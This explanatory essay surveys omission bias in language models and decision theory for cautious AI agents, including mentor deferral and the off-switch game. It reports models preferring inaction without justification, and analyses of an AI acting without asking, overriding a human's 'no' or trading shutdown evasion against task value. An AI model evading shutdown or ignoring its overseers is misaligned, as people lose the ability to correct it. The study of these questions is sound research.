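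*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. The friend waits for the driver's instruction in one version, and will go ahead unless the driver objects in the other. A model that says it would do nothing in both versions has chosen to leave the deer suffering in the first and let the friend kill it in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and they count saying it would intervene both times as action bias.

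| Model | Omission bias | Action bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

The larger model in each family had less omission bias. These percentages overstate how common the bias is in moral dilemmas generally, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to follow different moral philosophies. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% in these cases and 17% in a random sample of all the cases they had written.

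They also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. One prompt resembled the reversal test, asking the model to answer, imagine the same case with the opposite default, and answer again. This prompt increased average omission bias. Asking the model to state a moral principle before answering reduced it, though some answers shifted to action bias instead. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with a cautious answer may use the later steps to justify it.

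A weakness of this test is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, so a model that merely tends to say "no" would appear to have omission bias. Even smaller details of presentation can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

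*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families for a tendency to say "no". It varied the wording, the order of the answers and their labels separately, and measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no", and most of its overall yes-no bias disappeared when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but without reasoning it had a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed. The newer models therefore don't all tend to say "no".

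Huang avoided the problem with "no" by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having other models classify the answers, though he did not measure omission bias. Nearly all the answers (97.5%) committed to one course of action, and the answers agreed well with the models' ratings of the same options. Combining this method with Lee and colleagues' paired dilemmas would show whether a model prefers inaction itself or only the word "no", which usually stands for it.

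## The view that AI systems should hold back when errors cannot be undone

Several of the language models in those experiments preferred inaction when nothing justified it. Some AI researchers still want to build caution into AI systems, at least for situations where a mistake could be permanent.

A learning program usually tries different behaviours, sees how well each one works, and gradually drops the bad ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all the theory behind such programs assumes that later successes can make up for any mistake. This assumption is harmless for a program that recommends films, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. An agent that tries 20 new actions, each with a 5% chance of destroying it, has only a 36% chance of surviving.

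Regret, the usual measure of an agent's success, hides the danger of irreversible errors. It is how much worse the agent does than some reference policy, such as the best one available. Standard theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink to zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare.

Caution alone can't guarantee that an agent avoids irreversible errors. In what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't know which is which. No strategy can guarantee a good result without a further assumption, such as that the agent can ask for help or safely do nothing.

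### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that avoids causing unprecedented events, even when its designers can't list the events they fear. The agent has many world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that follow any action. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it as evidence comes in. At each step it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then applies the maxmin rule, following the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

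The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers already trust. The agent defers to the mentor whenever its best worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible reward. It also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its current beliefs, and defers if the mentor would earn more under these models than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin.

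Suppose a warehouse robot can take its usual route or a shortcut across an old floor. It has three world-models.

| World-model | Probability | Reward from usual route | Reward from shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both floors are sound | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B: the old floor will collapse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: both floors will collapse | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut is worth 0.54 on average and the usual route 0.45, so an agent that maximises expected value takes the shortcut. The pessimistic robot's choice depends on β.

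| β | Models it considers | Worst case, usual route | Worst case, shortcut | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | Takes the shortcut |
| 0.8 | A and B | 0.5 | 0 | Mostly takes the usual route |
| 0.95 | A, B and C | 0 | 0 | Asks the mentor |

The evidence is the same in every row. Raising β first makes the robot keep to the status quo and then makes it stop choosing for itself. With β at 0.8 it still asks occasionally. If it is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, and the random margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, it asks 12% of the time. (It draws model A six times in ten, and the margin is then below the difference of 0.4 one time in five.)

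These random questions matter because an agent that holds back may never get the evidence it needs to act. Once the robot has used its usual route safely, it can discard model C. But it learns nothing about the old floor by taking that route, so A remains twice as probable as B however long the robot waits. If it asks and the mentor crosses the old floor safely, it can discard B and take the shortcut from then on, even with β at 0.95.

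Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies to any event that has never happened, provided it isn't too complicated for the agent's models to represent. Alongside the true world-model, the agent holds a copy in which all rewards are 0 from the moment the event happens. Until then the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour either, and the copy's probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the copy. Any policy that leads to the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks. If w is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most

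(1 − β) / (c × w).

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, limiting this chance to 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise the probability of the true model, so that a lower β is enough.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's own policy eventually performs at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time instead of simply imitating the mentor.

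These proofs assume that the true world-model and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, and that the rewards it receives never fall below some positive minimum. The safety theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will avoid harmless novelties. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good. The performance result is also weaker than it sounds because, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note, under guarantees of this kind an agent's performance is measured from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has ruined its prospects still meets the guarantee, because nothing it could do from there would be better.

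### Learning by asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not assign probabilities to world-models. In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances across all rounds is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. Multiplying the chances shows how small risks accumulate. For example, a machine that runs a 1% risk every day has about a 3% chance of lasting a year.

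The agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. If the mentor brakes gently at 50 km/h, braking gently is probably safe at 51 km/h. Formally, the extra risk from reusing an answer is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even with this help, if the agent asks in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret in the general setting tends to 1, which means that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many short sections, each with one right action out of two. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

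Suppose there are 1,000 sections and 100,000 rounds, L is 1, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent asks 100 times. It has no answer for at least 900 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 4,000 on average, but after about 45,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a family that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres", with x unknown. A few answers from the mentor narrow down x, which helps the agent at every distance, whereas the agent in the worst case needed a separate answer for each section. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every combination of actions, which is 1 for the braking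 rules. Plaut and colleagues require either a finite VC dimension and inputs that are not too concentrated, or a stricter kind of simplicity.

Their algorithm gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and usually follows one of those. Sometimes it asks the mentor at random, which keeps the weights accurate and mistakes rare. Before taking an action, it also checks how far the current input is from those for which the mentor has recommended that action, and asks if none is close enough. This check limits the harm from each mistake.

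As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks tend to zero. With n features describing each input, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on the share of rounds with questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million rounds with one feature are 1% for regret and 10% for questions. With ten features, they are 52% and 72%. A real agent might do better, but the bounds guarantee little for a machine that has to interpret camera images.

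Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and whose actions affect the situations they face later. Again, the average regret and the rate of asking tend to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about all of them.

### Abstaining without a mentor

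Supervising every AI system may be impractical, and help may come too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round, the agent either commits to following a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and does not reveal what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

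Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy works well in the most familiar situation, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance. For a run of T rounds, their algorithm sets a trusted region extending a distance of ln T from the most familiar situation. For a million rounds that is about 14 units, so if L is 1, the agent can't lose much more than 14 by committing once inside the region. That is small compared with what it might gain over the whole run. The agent always abstains outside the region. It divides the region itself into small boxes and commits in each one until it is statistically confident that committing there does harm.

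An agent with no observations acts in a fairly familiar situation but does nothing in a very unfamiliar one, because it could lose more from a single error there.

The bound on the agent's total expected regret grows in proportion to

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × v,

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and v is the share of inputs outside the trusted region. The part before the plus sign is the loss from learning inside the region, and the rest is what the agent misses by abstaining outside it. If the inputs always come from the same distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero, but slowly. An agent that always abstains never misses more than 1 per round. With one feature, L + σ² = 1, no inputs outside the region and no hidden constants, the bound improves on that only after about 25 million rounds.

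Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If inputs can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution can't help when every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, every input is 1,000 units away and L is 1. Committing might be worth 1 every time or −999 every time, and the agent can find out only by trying. It may miss a gain of 1,000 if it never commits, but it may lose 999 if it commits once.

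Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent has no choice but to abstain, which is a stronger claim than their proof supports. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is 499.5 for committing once and 500 for never committing. With L at 10, committing once could lose 9,999, and abstaining is clearly better. The case for inaction still depends on either comparing the two losses, as in expected-utility theory, or giving extra weight to the worst case.

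### The off-switch game

A machine may also be unsure what its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether this uncertainty would give the machine a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know how good its plan is for her. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide.

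*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 18, or 8 more than booking at once. The question has the same role as the forager's test, so if asking annoyed Alice by more than 8, Rob should book without asking.

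Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse for a robot than acting or switching off, if the human approves exactly the plans that are good for her. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is confident of one. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the human is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 because the human would reject the hotel if its value were negative, so the robot should still ask.

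But people make mistakes. Suppose Alice makes the wrong decision 12% of the time, whether a plan is good or bad. If Rob is certain that a plan is worth 10, asking her is worth only 8.8, so Rob should go ahead. If Rob instead thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, asking is worth 4.8 and acting only 2, so Rob should ask. Rob's willingness to ask depends on its own doubt as well as on her reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

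*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human makes mistakes of this kind, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. However, a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

### Why a machine might not defer

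Neth's main objection is that Alice's answer may not reveal what she wants, because a bad microphone might garble it or she might be deceiving herself. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability e. When the hotel's value ranges from −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. When the value ranges from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26e and booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob should ask unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. However rare her errors are, a robot that is confident enough that an action is good will act without asking.

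By deferring, Rob learns Alice's answer but also gives up the option of booking if she says no. If 2% of her answers are wrong, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel after she says no, because Rob was so confident beforehand that she would. Booking is then worth 2.8 on average, so if Rob were free to ignore her answer, Rob would book whatever she said.

This behaviour serves Alice well if Rob is right about her tastes. But the game was meant to make a machine safe even when its designers have given it mistaken beliefs about what people want, and a confidently mistaken machine is especially unlikely to ask.

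The proof also assumes that the robot values information, and some designs for cautious agents don't guarantee this. Suppose a maxmin agent can bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight, winning 10 on heads and losing 8 on tails. The bet is worth 1, so the agent takes it. Then suppose someone has drawn a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, and offers to tell the agent whether the two results match (heads with black, or tails with white). If they match, the chance of heads equals the chance that the ball is black, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the chance of heads is just as uncertain if they don't match. Either answer would make the agent refuse the bet, so it prefers not to hear one.

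Neth warns that agents that use sets of priors or give extra weight to bad outcomes can have reason to avoid learning what people want. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because a separate rule determines when it asks.

Finally, the robot has to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating can take too much computation, and a robot that doubts its own updating will sometimes do better to refuse free information. Neth concludes that designers must choose between strong assumptions, whose guarantees may not apply to real machines, and weak assumptions, which prove little. Neth doesn't estimate how often a machine would fail to defer, but argues that misleading answers are common and that a single failure could do permanent harm.

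### Letting people leave options unranked

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who finds the answers incomparable still has to choose one. If she chooses at random and sees the same pair twice, she will contradict herself half the time. A machine that learns from her choices will treat her as unreliable, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

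Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options, and representing their preferences with several scales of value. In one version, a person might judge answers by both accuracy and kindness, and prefer one answer to another only if it scores higher on both. This resembles Bewley's unanimity rule, with scales of value in place of priors. The machine would no longer treat a conflict of values as carelessness, but its designers would still have to decide what it does when it can't rank the options either.

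They also propose that an instruction to shut down should take priority over any task. If evading a shutdown counted as a loss of 1,000, a task worth 1,001 would justify it. Absolute priority prevents this but could cause far more inaction than designers intend. If a robot first compares its options by the probability of evading a shutdown, and considers their usefulness only when they tie, it will give up any amount of usefulness to reduce that probability even slightly. To avoid this, its designers would have to let it ignore very small differences in probability.

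### What the guarantees depend on

An agent that learns from a mentor is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor's policy carries a 1 in 10,000 daily risk of catastrophe, an agent with no regret has a 69% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

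Approving plans can also be harder than demonstrating what to do. In the work of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues, mentors only have to act well themselves, whereas the human in the off-switch game has to judge a plan the machine devised. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself.

When an agent has no mentor, abstaining has to be safe. Liaw and Plaut's agent always gets a payoff of 0 for abstaining, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't stay safe by doing nothing. It needs a reliable way to pull over, which someone has to design and test before the car can depend on it.

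A pessimistic agent needs the true world-model, or something close to it, among those it considers. Suppose the old warehouse floor weakens a little each time someone crosses it and will collapse on the tenth crossing. None of the robot's three models includes this. After the mentor crosses once without harm, the robot discards B and C and relies entirely on A. Raising β to 0.99999 makes no difference, because the robot has no other model to consider. Cohen and Hutter's theory allows a set of models large enough to include practically any world a computer program could simulate, but no practical method can do the agent's calculations with a set that large.

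## Does low confidence justify keeping the status quo?

Someone who keeps the status quo because she has little evidence relies on two claims. The first is that she may treat a poorly supported probability differently from a well-supported one of the same size. The second is that she should stay with what she has when she can't rank her options. A forager could accept the first claim and still question whether being undecided about a berry is a reason to leave it.

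### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects the first claim. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Elga then asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers think this evidence is too unspecific to support an exact probability, and that a reasonable person's probability might instead range from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person must have an exact probability, although two such people could have different ones.

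Suppose someone offers her two bets, one after the other. On Bet A, she loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. On Bet B, she wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. She knows about both bets in advance, learns nothing between them and cares only about money. If she takes both, she wins $5 whatever comes out of the bag.

If p is the probability of toothpaste, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. Someone with an exact probability takes A if it is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. For someone whose probability runs from 0.1 to 0.8, A's expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5 and B's from −7.5 to 10, so each bet is worse than nothing under some of her priors. If she keeps to the status quo each time, she refuses both bets and misses the $5 she would be certain to gain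 by taking both.

The same problem arises with a narrower range. If her probabilities run from 0.45 to 0.55, she takes both of these bets, but she refuses both if she can win only $11 on each instead of $15. Elga notes that such a pair exists for any range. But the argument needs both bets, because refusing A alone is reasonable for anyone with an exact probability of 0.7. It therefore doesn't apply to a forager who leaves one berry and never faces a related choice.

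A defender of ranges could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of her range, here 0.45, and take both bets. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste at exactly $45. Elga points out that if the evidence is too weak to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.

### Replies to Elga

The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets, because he thinks she need not judge two separate choices by the same probability. Elga admits he has no further argument against this. He can only ask readers to imagine someone who knowingly turns down a certain $5, and to agree that she has made a mistake.

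Other philosophers deny that people with ranges of probabilities have to refuse. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga values each bet in isolation, although what someone finally wins from A depends on whether she also takes B. This matters under the maxmin rule, which values each option using the prior least favorable to it. If she has taken A, keeping it alone is worth −5 at worst, while adding B guarantees 5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, B is worth −7.5 at worst, so she will refuse it too. Looking ahead, she takes A because it leads to a certain 5 rather than 0, and then she takes B. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, also defend the maxmin rule against Elga.

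Looking ahead doesn't help someone who follows Bewley's unanimity rule and keeps the status quo when undecided. Suppose she is offered bet A and then bet B. Whether or not she holds A, adding B is better under some priors and worse under others, so she predicts that she will refuse B. She therefore considers A on its own and refuses it too. She does better if she chooses a whole plan at the start, because taking both bets beats taking neither under every prior.

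| How she decides, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 | Bets she takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, each bet on its own | Neither | 0 |
| Maxmin, looking ahead | Both | 5 |
| Unanimity and inertia, looking ahead | Neither | 0 |
| Unanimity and inertia, choosing a whole plan | Both | 5 |

Chandler proves that at least one rule for sets of priors satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, but the most permissive rules still violate it.

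The planner in the last row has to carry out her plan. Once she holds A, she is undecided about B, and she takes it only because she planned to. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. A defender of planning says Sally may refuse B if it is offered alone, but must take it if she has just refused A and planned to take B. Yet B's payoffs and her beliefs are the same in both cases. Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans gives her no more reason to act than a rule against breaking mirrors.

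A planner can answer that refusing B would leave her with a worse sequence of choices than another she could have made. But she then concedes that what she ought to do depends on what she has already turned down, which is never true of someone who maximises expected money with an exact probability. Bradley and Steele (2014) think Elga's assumptions are too strong, and argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

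Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer Elga's objection by treating them as a case of vagueness, like the word "bald". A common way to reason with a vague word is to consider every way of making it exact and accept whatever holds in all of them. Under every exact probability, she should take at least one of the bets, so this is definitely true even if there is no definite answer about which one. On this view, as on Elga's, refusing both is a mistake.

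Except for Levi's, these replies defend having a range of probabilities, but not refusing every bet whose value is in doubt. Chandler gives a reason to want a range. Someone with no opinion about a quantity should be no more confident that it lies in one interval than in another of the same length. Suppose you know only that a car takes between one and two minutes to drive a mile. If you spread your probability evenly over the possible times, there is a 1/2 chance that it takes less than a minute and a half. But the car's speed is between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and if you spread your probability evenly over speeds, there is a 2/3 chance that it is going faster than 40, which is the same event. So no single distribution expresses a lack of opinion about both time and speed.

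### Evidence from people and simulations

People may well have the incomplete preferences Bewley describes. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports experimental evidence that some preferences are incomplete because people hold several priors about an event of unknown probability. Such experiments have to separate indecision from indifference, for instance by checking whether a small bonus on one option settles the choice. Even a clear result would show only that people have incomplete preferences, not whether those preferences are rational. The vaccine experiments also found a common pattern of choice, and most psychologists who study it call it a bias. Judging whether incomplete preferences are rational requires a standard, such as how much people lose by having them.

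Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, judge ways of making decisions by their payoffs. They placed simulated agents on a grid of randomly generated decision problems and let natural selection favour the types that earned more. Some agents maximised expected utility with a single probability distribution. Others had sets of distributions and either used maxmin or minimised their greatest possible regret, the amount by which another action would have been better. The agents with sets could survive, and they did better in games with other agents than in decisions made alone. When the games rewarded coordination, they could do far better than the expected-utility agents.

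In a small example, two foragers each get 10 if they both go to the river, 6 if they both go to the hill, and nothing if they split up. A forager who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will go to the river goes to the hill (an expected 4.2 against 3), and one who thinks the chance is 60% goes to the river. If their guesses differ, they may miss each other. Two foragers who rule out no probability and minimise their maximum regret always meet, because both go to the river, where the most they can regret is 6, compared with 10 at the hill.

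When undecided, the agents in these simulations all used their sets of priors to choose an action rather than keep to a status quo, so their success provides little evidence about inertia.

### Why should inaction win?

When neither eating the berry nor leaving it is better under all her priors, the forager has no more reason to leave it than to eat it, which is why Bewley had to assume inertia separately. A rule called maximality, which doesn't need that assumption, permits any option that no other option beats under every prior, so she may eat the berry or leave it.

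Under inertia, foragers with the same evidence but different habits should make opposite choices, so any justification for inertia must come from something other than that evidence. It could be the effort of changing a habit, or the fact that poisoning is permanent while the bush will still be there tomorrow. Those are good reasons to wait, but they would be equally good for someone who knew the exact probability of poisoning.

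### When nobody knows the long-run effects

The choice between maximality and inertia matters most when every option may have huge, unpredictable effects. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider whether to get up early or sleep in. Getting up early might make someone more productive, which could change the distant future for better or worse. If distant effects make up most of an action's expected value and nobody can estimate them, it is unclear how a rational person should choose. Thorstad and Mogensen call this the problem of decision paralysis.

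Gathering evidence first doesn't solve the problem, because that is also an action, and its long-run effects are just as unknown. Exact probabilities don't help much either. If getting up early has a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in has a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance, an agent should sleep in, but nobody can tell such small probabilities apart. If she uses a set of priors instead, a permissive rule allows her to spend the day poisoning pigeons, because some prior favours it. A rule that requires an option to be best under every prior forbids both getting up and sleeping in.

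Thorstad and Mogensen respond by asking how people should decide rather than which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-term effects. Someone with $500 should pass the decision to a larger organisation if she can. Someone lying in bed should choose quickly, considering only short-term consequences.

Detailed models take effort, and they can predict worse than simple ones. If you are estimating how many miles a car will last, adding the driver's weight to your model tends to make its predictions less accurate, because the model fits chance patterns in the data. A model of the far future has many more inputs like this.

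This advice doesn't favour the status quo in any of the three cases. Its weakness is that it is hard to test. Statisticians can test whether a simple model of car mileage beats a complex one by trying both on new cars. But as Thorstad and Mogensen note, nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early, so nobody can check whether ignoring them leads to better decisions.

Anthony DiGiovanni made a more sceptical argument in a series of essays in 2025. In his view, people are unaware of so many of an action's possible effects on the distant future that they can't compare its total value with that of any alternative. Impartial altruism, the aim of doing as much good as possible for everyone, then gives no guidance, even on whether to pursue a project or do nothing. An altruist can still choose for other reasons, such as keeping a promise.

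One could object that unanimity is too demanding. Suppose that, depending on the prior, one project is worth between −1 and 100 compared with doing nothing, and another between −100 and 1. Under unanimity, neither is comparable with doing nothing, though the first looks much more promising. Ranking projects by the midpoint of their range would place the first above doing nothing and the second below it. But Thorstad and Mogensen object to such rules because only the best and worst cases affect the result, and for the distant future those cases range from flourishing across the galaxy to astronomical suffering.

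### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap*, a 2026 essay criticising DiGiovanni's argument, uses simulations to compare agents that handle indecision differently. The AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulations and wrote the essay. A software engineer directed the work and posted it online, and says he read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, each agent chooses at each of 500 steps between a safe option worth 0 and ten interventions of unknown value. The true values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, so about half the interventions do harm. Trying an intervention gives the agent a noisy signal of its value. One agent has a single prior. Two others share a set of priors under which the average value of an intervention could be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. One of these two acts only if an intervention is better than the safe option under every prior,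 and the other picks at random among the options that no other option beats under every prior. A fourth agent chooses an intervention at random at every step.

| Agent | Average total value over 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Single prior | About 661 |
| Set of priors, picks freely | About 670 |
| Set of priors, keeps to the safe option | 0 |
| Random interventions | Close to 0 |

The agent that kept to the safe option never acted in any of the 300 runs. It had no evidence, so it didn't act, and so it never got any. The agent that picked freely began with 11 options it couldn't rule out, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one. According to the essay, the loss here comes from treating the safe option as the default, and having a set of priors adds almost nothing to it.

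The zero follows from the setup. That agent's lowest estimate starts at −1.5 for every intervention, and only its own actions could change it, so one run would have shown as much as 300. The agent also stays trapped only if it has no other way to learn. In the earlier comparison, the forager who followed Bewley's rule started eating after nine safe meals because other people were eating the berries. The result for the free picker is more informative because its rule doesn't guarantee that it will match an agent with a single prior.

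But the free picker relies on being able to recover from its mistakes. Each bad choice loses a little value at one step, and the picker has hundreds of steps to make up the loss. If one of the ten interventions would end the run with an enormous loss, picking freely would be a terrible policy, because the picker has about a 60% chance of trying any particular intervention within the first ten steps.

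The second simulation removes feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and has no evidence favouring either. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess and tossing a coin both average about 0, the same as abstaining. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this one.

The third model concerns a policy of exploring. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step if it turns out well, and causes a single loss of 50 if it turns out badly, after which the agent goes back to the familiar one. Trying it once reveals which it is. If the agent has T steps, exploring gains T in the good case and loses 51 in the bad one, counting the step it wasted. The threshold for exploring is therefore the cost of error as a share of both costs, as it was for the berry:

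p > 51 / (51 + T).

Exploring is better than staying at home only if the probability of a good result is above 0.84 with 10 steps, 0.34 with 100 steps, or 0.09 with 500 steps. If an agent can say only that the probability is between 0.15 and 0.9, then with 500 steps exploring is better under every prior, so even an agent that follows the unanimity rule should explore. Although the agent can't rank the two activities before trying them, it can rank the policies of exploring and staying at home.

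### Is the feedback strong enough?

In the comments on the essay, DiGiovanni pointed out that he had never recommended inaction as a default, so the first simulation doesn't test his view.

He also objected that becoming aware of new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of every consideration that determines whether an action does good or harm overall. In the third model, a single step reveals everything that matters. But a forager who tries a new berry finds out whether it makes her ill, not whether clearing the bushes will flood the valley in a hundred years.

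His other objection is that nobody knows how many steps there are. If the lowest probability is 0.15, exploring is better under every prior only when there are more than 289 steps. An agent that can't rule out a shorter future is undecided again. The same happens if the possible harm is larger. With 500 steps, some prior favours staying at home once the loss in the bad case exceeds about 87. Claude's essay argues that a long enough future outweighs any finite harm. This is true in the model, but an agent has to know that its future is that long.

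The engineer answered that any real gain in information should let an agent rule out some options, unless the gain is too small to matter. He thinks that making and checking short- and medium-term forecasts also improves long-term judgement, and he takes DiGiovanni to disagree. If so, their dispute is partly factual, because old forecasts could show whether people who predict well one year ahead also predict well twenty years ahead. No record could show whether this holds over the thousands of years that concern DiGiovanni.

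### How a hesitant agent can learn that nothing matters

An agent can also get stuck after acting and learning a great deal. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) analyses a worker who has a single prior and updates it correctly. She has to make one decision on each of several projects. She doesn't know which decisions are right or how bad the wrong ones are, and she has a default that takes no effort. She is also underconfident, meaning she is certain that her ability is lower than it is.

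Suppose there are three projects, and making the right decisions raises her output by 5 over the default but takes effort worth 1. She should make them, for a net gain of 4. Suppose also that she underestimates her best possible output by 6.

If she makes the right decisions, she sees that small changes to them would make no difference to her output. This could be because all three decisions are exactly right or because wrong decisions wouldn't reduce her output. The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, but Bayesian updating still favours the one that more of the possibilities she started with come close to matching.

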